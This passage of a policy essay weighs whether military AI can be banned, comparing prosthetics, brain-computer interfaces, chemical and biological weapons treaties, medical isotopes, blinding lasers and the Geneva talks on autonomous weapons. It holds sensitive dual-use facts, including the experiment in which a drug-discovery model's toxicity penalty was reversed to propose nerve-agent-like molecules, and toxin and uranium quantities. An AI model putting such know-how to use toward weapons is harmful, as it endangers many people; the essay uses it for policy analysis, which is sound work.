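Here s is the object's current position in the image and s* is the position it should have, so their difference is the error to correct. M converts an error in the image into a movement of the joints, and λ sets how strongly the wrist responds. When the wearer tenses a muscle, the tracking stops and the software sets the wrist to grasp the object from the top or the side. The wearer then closes the fingers with further muscle signals.

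Nothing in this equation depends on whether the object is a mustard bottle or a truck.

### The same stages in a weapon

AI in Ukrainian drones recognises targets, tracks them and steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The stages compare like this:

| Stage | Muscle-controlled hand | Hannes arm | Strike drone with AI |
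|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Electrodes on the skin | Camera in the palm, plus electrodes | Camera on the drone |
| Training data | Muscle recordings of 15 hand positions | Computer-generated images of 15 household objects | Images of military targets |
| What the model estimates | Which grip the wearer wants | Where the object is and how to grasp it | Where a target is and what kind it is |
| Who chooses | The wearer | The wearer | An operator or, in an autonomous weapon, the software |
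| Result | The hand moves | The wrist turns and the wearer closes the fingers | The drone hits the target |

Some of the hardware in prosthetics and drones is also closely related. The muscle-controlled hand ran its network on a Jetson TX2, a small computer made by Nvidia. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a later model, the Jetson Orin, in the V2U. Russia's Shahed MS001 attack drone reportedly has one too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Nvidia replied that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups, and does not design them for military purposes. This supports Brooks, because a chip can work in a weapon even if nobody designed it for one.

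The training data differ much more. Photographs of mustard bottles don't teach a model to recognise a howitzer, and even good military data may not be enough. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says armoured vehicles are fairly easy to recognise because they look so different from anything else nearby. But both armies rely on civilian vehicles for transport, and a drone could hardly identify those as targets unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in.

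Mistakes also have different consequences in prosthetics and in weapons. When an artificial hand forms the wrong grip, its wearer can usually try again. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

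The most important difference for a ban is whose intention the system serves when it acts. The model in an artificial hand estimates what its wearer wants, while a targeting model classifies someone else, who has no say in the result. Prosthetics engineers work to keep the wearer in control so that the arm doesn't grab objects just because it recognises them. In this respect, the Hannes arm resembles what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which may track targets and time its own fire but is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

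So Brooks is largely right about recognition and tracking but wrong about the decision to attack. The surrounding software handles that decision, and an engineer could remove the human trigger from it without retraining the model. This difference is hard to build into the technology, although a rule could easily state it.

### From an artificial arm to a simulated aircraft

DARPA began its Revolutionizing Prosthetics programme in the mid-2000s, when many American soldiers were surviving the loss of a limb in Iraq and Afghanistan. Geoffrey Ling, the army doctor who launched it, had served in combat hospitals in both countries. According to DARPA's *From Idea to Market in Eight Years* (2014), amputees still generally used body-powered devices, in particular a split hook invented in 1912.

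According to Neurotech Reports at the time, the programme had two tracks. DEKA received $18.1 million for the first, which was meant to deliver a working arm by the end of 2007. The second aimed to have an arm under direct neural control ready for clinical trials within four years. The programme also produced the Modular Prosthetic Limb, which a paralysed person could move through a brain implant.

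One of its users was Jan Scheuermann, who was paralysed from the neck down. Surgeons implanted two arrays of 96 electrodes in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and she learned to feed herself chocolate with the arm. After two years, the researchers wondered whether she could control a different machine. McLoughlin and Probasco (2016) recount in *Brain-Machine Interfaces* that the team unplugged the arm and connected a flight simulator adapted to convert wrist movements into joystick movements. Scheuermann had never flown a plane. At first she imagined moving her wrist, but soon she just pictured how the plane should move.

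*Flight simulation using a Brain-Computer Interface* (Kryger, Wester and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment in more detail. Over six sessions, the researchers varied the type of plane, the view, the sensitivity of the controls and how brain signals mapped onto them. They judged success by whether Scheuermann could perform requested manoeuvres, hold a flight path and avoid dives, spins and crashes. By the end, she could control both a jet and a propeller plane. The researchers suggested that flying could become a new form of recreation for people with disabilities.

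The simulated jet was an F-35 fighter. DARPA presented the result in February 2015 at a conference called "Future of War". Its director, Arati Prabhakar, said, "We've also opened this door" (The Washington Times, 2015). According to Wired's *Woman Controls a Fighter Jet Sim Using Only Her Mind*, DARPA officials nevertheless insisted that Scheuermann was not a test pilot for mind-controlled drones.

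The experiment is good evidence that a brain-computer interface is dual use, because once software has converted brain activity into a direction and a speed, those numbers can steer an arm or an aircraft. It is much weaker evidence of a military capability. There was one participant, the researchers judged her flying by eye, and the plane was simulated. An able-bodied pilot can already use a joystick without having brain surgery. McLoughlin and Probasco also point out that the implant sampled a few hundred neurons, whereas moving a natural limb involves hundreds of millions, and that implants of this kind last several years instead of a lifetime.

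Brain-computer interfaces have improved a lot since then. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) describe a paralysed participant in California who used one to remotely drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Michigan. The participant reacted at least as quickly and precisely as people without paralysis. This removes one reason for armed forces to ignore the technology, but the need for surgery remains a strong reason to do so.

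### Restoring function and enhancing it

If medical and military devices share their methods, a rule might instead allow devices that restore a lost ability and forbid those that enhance a healthy person. But whether a device restores or enhances depends on the user's starting point. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a 2025 study, a paralysed man flew a virtual drone around obstacle courses by trying to move his fingers. Flying a drone was the ability he most wanted restored. A healthy soldier using the same kind of interface to steer a drone would presumably count as enhanced.

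Engineers can also make the same device exceed normal human abilities. The National Academies' *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) describes a prosthesis as a combination of sensors, a processing unit and actuators (motors and other parts that produce movement), and an autonomous robot has much the same components. The report found that artificial limbs and eyes were still far worse than natural ones, but found no reason in principle why an arm couldn't be stronger than a human arm or an eye couldn't see infrared light. It also warned that such devices shift the boundaries between disability, normal function and enhancement, on which some laws depend.

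Exoskeletons, which are powered frames that a person wears, already have both civilian and military uses. Some help wheelchair users stand and walk. Others let soldiers lift loads they couldn't manage unaided, although the designers intended these for moving supplies rather than for direct combat. A rule could distinguish the two kinds by purpose, but that approach has its own problems, which medicines and toxins illustrate better.

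The distinction between therapy and enhancement would also be the wrong basis for a ban on military AI. An injured soldier who gets an artificial arm and returns to duty has had therapy, but the use is military. A civilian who wears a brainwave-reading headband, which shops already sell, to improve their focus is seeking enhancement. A ban on enhancement would prohibit the civilian's headband but allow the soldier's arm.

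Some recent military work is clearly enhancement but far from being a weapon. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight trainer tested on military student pilots. The system uses their brain signals to estimate how hard they are working and adjusts the difficulty of the simulated flight. It requires no surgery, and an airline could presumably use it too.

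### Rules for brain technology

Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, survey these uses for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They use "neurotechnology" to mean any device that monitors or alters the nervous system or connects it to a machine. They consider thought-controlled uncrewed vehicles one of the most likely military uses, and commanders' manipulation of soldiers through implants one of the more speculative ones. Most of the military research is still limited to laboratories in a few countries.

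UN discussions of neurotechnology have so far mostly concerned human rights and ethics, and have rarely covered disarmament. Mantellassi and Madziwa expect export controls to become relevant first, because commercial devices will probably spread before armed forces commonly use them. The U.S. Commerce Department has asked companies for their views on controlling brain-computer interfaces, and the European Union is working on its own controls. Both efforts are at an early stage.

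"Neurotechnology" covers too many things for a single control, so governments would have to specify which devices or components they mean. Mantellassi and Madziwa urge particular care not to hold back medical innovations, since medicine is still the technology's main use. The National Academies noted in 2014 that export controls on implants could also restrict where patients may travel, because patients carry the devices across borders.

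Existing treaties cover only part of the field. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons would apply to agents that attack the nervous system, but hardly to an implant that steers a drone. Such an implant would be a matter for the talks on autonomous weapons, where Mantellassi and Madziwa think neurotechnology could unsettle the idea of human control.

The difficulty is clearest with signals that a person gives unknowingly. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Dual Use* (2018) describes DARPA projects that record brain responses to possible targets to speed up image analysis. One was meant to warn soldiers of threats they had sensed but not consciously noticed. If a weapon fired on such a signal, its operator's brain would have reacted to the target, but it is doubtful that the operator would have selected it. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon depends on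 human intervention, and it doesn't settle whether an unconscious reaction counts as intervention.

*The Limits of Dual Use* proposes abandoning the label "dual use" and regulating specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military. It argues that rules about researchers' intentions don't bind later users. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme, for example, funded only research with an exclusively civilian focus, but other people can apply the results to weapons. The label also draws attention away from harmful uses outside the armed forces, such as scanning a suspect's brain without consent.

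This is a better starting point than asking whether a technology is military, but naming four areas does not separate legitimate use from misuse. Issues in Science and Technology acknowledges that the difference depends on context. An artificial arm for a wounded soldier, for example, belongs to the military area but harms nobody. A workable rule would have to be much narrower. It might forbid any weapon that fires on a signal its operator did not knowingly give, which would leave artificial arms unaffected.

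### What the analogy means for a ban

Prosthetics are a strong argument against banning technology that military and civilian AI share. A ban on training networks to classify signals, or on software that keeps an object in the centre of a picture, would stop work on artificial hands as well as drones. A ban on all AI for armed forces could also have ruled out DARPA's support for brain-controlled arms, and it would have prevented the tests of learned muscle control at military and veterans' hospitals.

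The same argument fails against a ban on autonomous weapons, or on particular ways of using them. An artificial arm isn't a weapon, and its wearer chooses what it does. Brooks's own article reports that the FDA approved the DEKA Arm through a fast route for new devices of low to moderate risk, and adds that DARPA's potentially lethal robots would not be eligible. The FDA assesses a finished device and the harm it could do, so it didn't need to find a military part of the algorithm.

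Brooks was mainly worried about blame. At the Geneva debate, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce, and compared it with Pope Innocent II's attempt to ban the crossbow in 1139. Arkin preferred to hold people accountable for illegal use, including the scientists involved. Brooks replied that a case against scientists would be difficult if the same people had written the same basic algorithms for medicine. This is a fair objection to prosecuting whoever invented a method, but it has less force against someone who connects the method to a warhead and removes the human decision to fire.

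Prosthetics does make a weapons ban harder to enforce. A workshop that builds camera-guided prosthetic arms could have the same small computers, tracking code and engineers that a drone maker needs. To tell whether it was making weapons, an inspector would also have to look for explosives and pictures of tanks, and the pictures would fit on a memory stick.

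## Medicines, toxins and medical isotopes as test cases

Medicine shares materials with weapons as well as methods. The toxin in Botox is one of the deadliest substances known, and for decades hospitals relied on an isotope made from bomb-grade uranium. Yet states have prohibited chemical and biological weapons without taking drugs such as Botox away from patients. Under the treaties, whether a substance is prohibited depends on what its owner wants it for. Most isotope producers have changed their process so that they can make the same isotope without bomb-grade uranium.

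### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a purpose criterion, a rule that bans an item based on its intended use rather than what it is made of. Article II counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

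The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and now has 189 parties according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, uses a similar formula. Its Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. According to Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the negotiators took "prophylactic" to cover diagnosis, treatment and immunisation. They took "protective" to cover masks, filters and detectors, but not a stock of germs kept for deterrence or retaliation.

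Whether a chemical is a weapon depends on what it is intended for. An inspector can't see intention, but can check whether the chemical's type and quantity fit its stated purpose. A waterworks might store several tonnes of chlorine, the first poison gas used on a large scale in the First World War, and both the type and the quantity would fit the purpose of disinfecting water. A drum of sarin at the same waterworks would be the wrong type of chemical, whatever the manager said it was for. A defence laboratory may keep a little sarin to test gas masks, but a hundred tonnes would be far more than the tests require.

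A mismatch between chemicals and their stated purpose shows that the purpose is false, but chemicals that match may still be intended as a weapon. If the owner of a waterworks planned to release its chlorine over a town, the chlorine would legally be a chemical weapon even though nothing in the tank had changed.

The Convention also contains lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor, called schedules, but these don't define what is forbidden. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon is covered, whether or not it is listed. The ban therefore applied to newly invented poisons from the start, while a ban based on a list would have needed an amendment for each one.

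The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some military uses of toxic chemicals, so its prohibition does not separate military from civilian uses. Article II allows armed forces to use these chemicals for protection and for any other military purpose that doesn't depend on poisoning people, such as fueling rockets.

Under both treaties, whether a delivery device is banned also depends on its design, which has proved an awkward test. The Biological Weapons Convention bans equipment "designed to use" biological agents for hostile purposes. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment that meant. The United States objected, arguing that the phrase covers equipment whose design shows that it could have no other use, or that it was intended to be capable of the forbidden use. Goldblat comments that few items would meet such criteria. A crop sprayer, for example, would spread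 pesticide or bacteria equally well.

### One toxin in two quantities

Botulinum toxin is the hardest case for any rule based on materials, because the medicine and the weapon use the same molecule. It blocks signals from nerves to muscles, so a tiny injection relaxes a muscle that won't stop contracting, while a larger dose paralyses the muscles needed for breathing. Dhaked, Singh and colleagues (2010), in *Botulinum toxin*, call it the first biological toxin licensed to treat human disease and write that one gram, evenly dispersed and inhaled, could kill more than a million people. The CDC, the American public health agency, put it in its most dangerous category of biological agents in 1999, according to *Botulinum Neurotoxins as Two-Faced Janus Proteins* (2025).

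Quantity separates the medical and military uses of botulinum toxin well. A standard vial of Botox contains roughly a billionth of a gram of the active toxin, so one lethal inhaled dose would take hundreds of vials. Iraq, by contrast, stockpiled 19,000 litres of concentrated toxin for weapons between 1985 and 1991, according to *Pathogenicity and virulence of Clostridium botulinum* (2023). No clinic has a use for that much. The review estimates that the stock could have killed everyone on Earth three times over, though this is theoretical because the toxin breaks down within a couple of hours of release.

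American regulators apply the same idea routinely. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance*, Botox counts as a controlled toxin throughout manufacturing and stops being one once it is in its final vials, ready for medical use. The molecule stays the same, but its form and the amount in one place change, and an inspector can check both. The program also sets amounts below which it doesn't regulate a doctor, researcher or manufacturer. For botulinum toxin, the limit is one milligram.

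International controls are much weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention refers to quantities, but Goldblat points out that its parties never agreed how much of any agent a country may need for peaceful work. They don't have to declare what they hold. Counting material works for some other kinds of arms control, but it isn't practical here because a few people can produce a large amount quickly in premises that are hard to identify. The Convention also doesn't restrict research, perhaps because offensive and defensive research look so alike. The Soviet Union falsely stated that it had no biological weapons, and the Convention gave other states no means of checking.

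The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same definition but adds compulsory declarations, permanent inspectors and limits on listed chemicals. Both treaties have a well-worded purpose criterion, so it explains little of the difference in how well states can check compliance with them.

### Exceptions for shellfish and for police

Saxitoxin shows how a treaty can adjust a quantity rule that gets in the way of medicine. Algae and bacteria produce this nerve poison, which builds up in shellfish. Laboratories need small samples of it to test seafood and diagnose poisoning. Saxitoxin and ricin are the only toxins in the Convention's strictest schedule, and states must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before sending any chemical in that schedule abroad. That is a long wait during an outbreak of shellfish poisoning, so in 1999 the parties agreed that for transfers of 5 milligrams or less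 for medical or diagnostic purposes, the states involved can notify the OPCW as late as the moment of transfer.

Purpose alone would not have been enough for this exception, since anyone can falsely claim a diagnostic use. The quantity limit keeps the harm from a false claim small. Regulators chose the 5-milligram limit to suit this particular rule, not because it marks a natural threshold. The American domestic programme, whose limit serves a different function, starts to regulate saxitoxin only above 500 milligrams.

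The treaty's list of permitted purposes has caused more trouble. It includes "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", which lets police use tear gas although armies may not use it as a method of warfare. It is less clear whether police may also use drugs that act on the brain. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, which are related to surgical anaesthetics, into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 hostages. About 130 of the hostages died, most of them from the drugs.

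Supporters of a broad reading could point to the word "including", which suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control. Critics replied that a state could then develop and stockpile incapacitating weapons and call them police equipment. The OPCW explains that the Convention does not name these drugs, but that its definition of a toxic chemical covers anything that causes "temporary incapacitation". On that view they are forbidden unless intended for a permitted purpose, so their legality still depends on what law enforcement means.

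In December 2021, 19 years after the theatre siege, the treaty's members decided by vote that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is not consistent with law enforcement. Russia opposed the decision. The flexible wording that let the treaty cover new poisons had also allowed a long argument about the exception for law enforcement. A ban on military AI that made an exception for "police" or "defensive" systems could lead to a similar argument.

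### Changing the civilian product

Botulinum toxin could not be made safe by weakening it, because its potency makes it useful as a medicine. Medical isotopes, by contrast, could be produced more safely without losing their medical value.

Doctors use a radioactive tracer called technetium-99m in tens of millions of scans a year, for example to see how well blood reaches the heart. It comes from the decay of molybdenum-99, which loses half its radioactivity every 66 hours, so nobody can stockpile it and reactors have to make more every week. Producers usually place a small uranium target in a research reactor for several days. Atoms of uranium-235 split, and about 6 percent of the splits produce molybdenum-99, which chemists then extract.

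Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235. For decades the big producers used targets enriched to about 93 percent, because a small target then yielded plenty of molybdenum. Uranium this enriched is also suitable for a bomb. The producers used 40 to 50 kilograms of it a year in the 2000s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form could be enough for one bomb. The reactors consumed only a few percent of the uranium in the targets, so the rest went into waste stores at civilian sites.

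But a scan doesn't require highly enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium, conventionally defined as uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, produces identical molybdenum and is impractical for building a bomb. At just under 20 percent, a target needs almost five times as much uranium to contain the same amount of uranium-235, so engineers had to pack the metal more densely and adapt the chemical processing. *Medical Isotope Production Without Highly Enriched Uranium*, a 2009 report by the US National Academies, found no technical reason why producers couldn't switch, and projected that costs would rise by less than 10 percent for most large producers.

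Argentina switched to producing medical isotopes from low-enriched uranium in 2002. South Africa began large-scale production with it in 2010 and finished converting in 2017. The Dutch producer converted in January 2018 and the Belgian one in 2023, while Canada's old reactor stopped regular production in 2016 without converting. Russia remained the main exception.

The switch took a lot of pressure as well as engineering. The United States supplied much of the bomb-grade uranium, and a law signed in January 2013 set a date for ending its export for isotope production. The government postponed the cutoff by two years, to January 2022, because other sources could not yet supply enough molybdenum. American public health insurance also paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without highly enriched uranium. Otherwise, producers who converted first would have had higher costs than those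 who waited. This is a commercial version of the worry about holding back while rivals don't.

The new targets are a strong barrier to a thief or a state without an enrichment plant, but a weaker one to a state that has a plant, because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching bomb grade.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

American officials had hoped for something far more ambitious in March 1946. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired a committee on controlling atomic energy, and David Lilienthal led its board of consultants, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report argued that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear programmes because the peaceful and military steps were too similar. It proposed instead to divide nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international authority would own or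 run the dangerous ones, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium in quantity. Countries could do safe work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, themselves.

This division would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the authority may run enrichment plants, finding a national enrichment plant is enough to prove a violation, whatever its owner intended.

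Power stations were a problem for the plan because they need the same kind of fuel as bombs. The report suggested that "denaturing" the fuel, by mixing in another isotope of the same element to make it unsuitable for weapons, could move some of them into the safe category. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a bomb maker could not remove the added isotope by ordinary chemistry.

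Denaturing was a sound idea for uranium, and medical isotope production applies it by using low-enriched targets. It largely failed for plutonium. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 and disclosed the test in 1977. In 1946, scientists who had worked on the bomb had already warned publicly that denaturing could not be a control system by itself, because a country with the right facilities could reverse it.

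The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no great power could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Its failure is evidence about relations between the United States and the Soviet Union more than about the line between safe and dangerous work. The later system of inspected national nuclear programmes left states in control of enrichment, which the report had wanted to avoid.

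### A drug-discovery model in reverse

In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, in effect tested whether a medical AI model could be made unfit for harmful use. Its model for proposing new drug molecules normally rewarded a useful effect on the body and penalised predicted toxicity. For a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological threats, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues reversed the penalty so that the model favoured toxic molecules.

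*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, published in 2022, reports that in less than six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

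The team did not make or test any of the molecules. The toxicity figures for the new ones are predictions, some of which may be wrong, and some of the molecules may be impossible to produce. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, told Scientific American that such programmes have repeatedly found theoretical possibilities unworkable in practice, and that regulating on this evidence might be premature. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) usefully separates the toxicity of the molecules from the ease of redirecting a model built for medicine. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, whether or not any particular molecule is as poisonous as predicted.

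The company had a good reason to model toxicity, and this is the detail that most complicates a ban. A drug designer has to know what is poisonous in order to avoid it. Isotope producers used bomb-grade uranium for convenience, but a drug-discovery model that could not predict toxicity would be a worse and more dangerous medical tool. In this respect, toxicity modeling is closer to botulinum toxin than to molybdenum-99.

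Since the experiment, the objection that designing a molecule on a computer is far from making a weapon has become somewhat weaker. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of experts, says that making chemical weapons has historically required hands-on experience as well as materials and equipment. It finds that AI planning tools and automated laboratories are reducing the need for some of that experience. Some laboratories also let customers run experiments remotely, without handling chemicals or equipment themselves. Authorities that look for suspicious purchases of these items may therefore miss some of this activity.

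The response so far has been mostly proposals and voluntary measures. Ekins says the journal's editor and reviewers cut details from the 2022 paper beyond those the researchers had already withheld. He and his colleagues later recommended ethics training, waiting lists for access and keeping a person involved. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, want developers to test models before release for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. *Harnessing Machine Learning for Accelerated Drug Discovery* (2026) describes deliberate attempts to provoke misuse, screening of generated compounds and controlled access as emerging strategies. Judging by its title, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) proposes restricting the data that models learn from.

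The OPCW's experts recommend a register of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and a list of warning signs that national authorities could look for, such as unusual patterns of queries. They also suggest that the OPCW use the same kind of AI to find dangerous chemicals that are not on its schedules. But the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Using a model to design a chemical weapon is already illegal under the purpose criterion, but there is no equivalent of the OPCW's inspectorate for AI models.

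### Quantity and material in software

The purpose criterion would be easy to write into an AI treaty. The treaty could prohibit using AI to select and attack people, whatever the technology, and still allow the same recognition software in a rescue drone. Like the chemical ban, it would cover methods invented after states signed it.

A similar rule for AI would lose much of the evidence that makes the chemical rule enforceable, because quantity would no longer indicate purpose. A hospital needs a billionth of a gram of botulinum toxin and a weapons programme needs litres, so an inspector who finds 19,000 litres has evidence of a weapons programme. A hospital and an army each need only one copy of an AI model, and either can make a thousand more for almost nothing. Computing power can be measured, but it doesn't show what a model is for.

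Type has a better equivalent in AI. A delivery company has no obvious need for software trained on pictures of tanks, or for a connection to a bomb release. Either would be the kind of mismatch that exposes a false purpose. But software, unlike a stock of toxin, is easy to remove before an inspection and restore afterwards.

The one setting in which software has a quantity is when a company runs a model on its own servers and can count the requests customers send. Ekins suggested limiting how many molecules each user could generate, much like the 5-milligram rule for saxitoxin. This might work against a criminal with an account, but it would not restrict a state that runs its own model or anyone who has downloaded one. Armed forces can usually run their own models and download existing ones.

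Redesigning the product faces a similar problem. Re-enriching diluted uranium takes an enrichment plant, whereas the drug-discovery team redirected its model and had results the same day. Developers can try removing dangerous knowledge from AI models, which would be most attractive where civilian users don't need it, as isotope producers didn't need bomb-grade uranium. A parcel drone, for example, doesn't need to recognise artillery. But removing an ability would be comparable to switching to low-enriched uranium only if restoring it were about as hard as building it from scratch, and no law of physics guarantees that for software.

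## How treaties, laws and export rules define the military part of AI

Chemical weapons law distinguishes a poison gas from an industrial chemical by purpose. Other rules depend on what an item is designed to do, whether a human controls an attack, or who the customer is. None of the rules discussed below contains a general definition of military AI, and some define what counts as military for reasons unrelated to prohibition.

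### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons while they were still in development. The ban is Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. It prohibits parties from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapons' combat functions.

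Many other military lasers can also damage an eye, including those that measure the distance to a tank or mark it for a guided bomb. The protocol leaves these lasers legal, whereas a ban on every laser capable of blinding would have prohibited them. It also doesn't treat accidental blinding during their legitimate use as a violation.

In 2015, soon after diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Critics objected that such a ban would hold back useful technology. Governments had had the same worry about lasers. The United States, which had already invested in blinding lasers, was willing to accept a ban if it didn't restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding or countering optical devices. Japan wanted to protect the use of lasers for guidance and measurement.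 Sweden said that no modern military force, including its own, would accept limits on access to laser technology. Twenty years after the protocol, armed forces were still developing laser guidance and surgeons routinely used lasers to correct eyesight.

The protocol on blinding lasers is good evidence that a ban can single out one use of a technology and leave the rest alone, but weaker evidence that such a ban restrains anyone. Human Rights Watch reported that nobody had produced blinding lasers or used them in war, and suggested that stigma may have contributed. But armed forces may also have had little need for them, and the protocol has no inspectors.

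Human Rights Watch would draw a similar line for AI. Self-driving cars and remote-controlled armed drones would stay legal. Research would be illegal only if the resulting technology could be used exclusively in fully autonomous weapons or was explicitly intended for them. Almost every AI model has more than one possible use, so in practice this rule would depend on intentions, which developers can leave unstated. The rule would be more useful against governments, which usually have to describe what they want in a contract. Human Rights Watch argues that countries shouldn't be allowed to contract for the development of fully autonomous weapons.

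Human Rights Watch also acknowledges that blinding lasers are one type of weapon, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform warfare in a way blinding lasers would not have. It concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons is even more pressing. That may be true, but their potential to transform warfare also makes a ban harder to get, because states are much less willing to give up a weapon they expect to need.

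Injuries from autonomous weapons are also harder to use as evidence than those from blinding lasers. People objected to the lasers because of the injury, which a doctor can diagnose. A bomb from an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a bomb that a pilot aimed, so the injury wouldn't reveal a violation. It may also be too late to ban autonomous weapons before they exist. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, but Ukrainian intelligence now considers Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous.

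### The definition agreed in Geneva

The CCW is also the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss the elements of a possible agreement, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

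The definition doesn't refer to AI. It could cover a weapon that follows simple hand-written rules, but it wouldn't cover an AI model without a weapon, however capable the model is. The drafters therefore didn't need to separate military algorithms from civilian ones.

The outer boundary of the weapon system is less clear. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari reads as those a weapon needs in order to work. In his example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without the data. The group's chair said that "operating together" means the same thing but avoids terms that delegations might understand differently.

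Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a separate program may confirm it, and any of several weapons may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to determine in advance what belongs to "the system". The word "capable" widens the definition further, because it could cover a component that only might contribute to an attack.

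The change in wording matters for dual-use technology. Suppose a commercial program that analyses satellite images sometimes supplies coordinates to an autonomous missile battery. The older wording would probably have left the program outside the weapon system, since the missiles work without it, but the new wording might include it. That would not necessarily ban the program, but Sari is concerned that states might have to review such components under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It is unclear whether the experts intended the new wording to have this effect.

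### Prohibited and regulated weapons

Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. The experts divided autonomous weapons into some that states should prohibit and others that they should regulate. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how this might work. (LAWS is the diplomats' abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

The draft would prohibit using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. States could not make or acquire weapons that can't be used lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures.

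All other autonomous weapons would be legal under certain conditions. Commanders would have to exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Commanders should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to disable itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.

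Most of the draft's prohibitions restate existing law, which already bars armed forces from using inherently indiscriminate weapons, with or without AI. The draft therefore separates lawful weapons from unlawful ones more than it separates autonomous weapons from those under human control. Human Rights Watch's proposal goes considerably further and would ban every system that inherently lacks meaningful human control.

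Under the draft, a system can meet the definition even if a human set parameters such as the type of target. The owner of the armed drone that patrols a road looking for trucks therefore couldn't exclude it just by arguing that the person who chose the type of truck had selected the target.

Several details changed before the experts adopted the final report. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France said that the report keeps the division between prohibitions and regulations but lacks some elements, including limits on how far a system may modify its own mission and legal reviews for modified systems. These provisions matter most for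 AI because software can change after a lawyer has approved the weapon.

The December draft contains no safeguard for peaceful technology, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has an article that protects the exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. India told the United Nations meeting that any future framework should not impede legitimate research, development and peaceful use. Such a clause would add little for civilian products with no connection to a weapon, since they already fall outside the definition. It would be more useful for products that armed forces might connect to a network. It could specify that a general-purpose component does not become part of a weapon system merely because its output may reach one.

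### The Review Conference of November 2026

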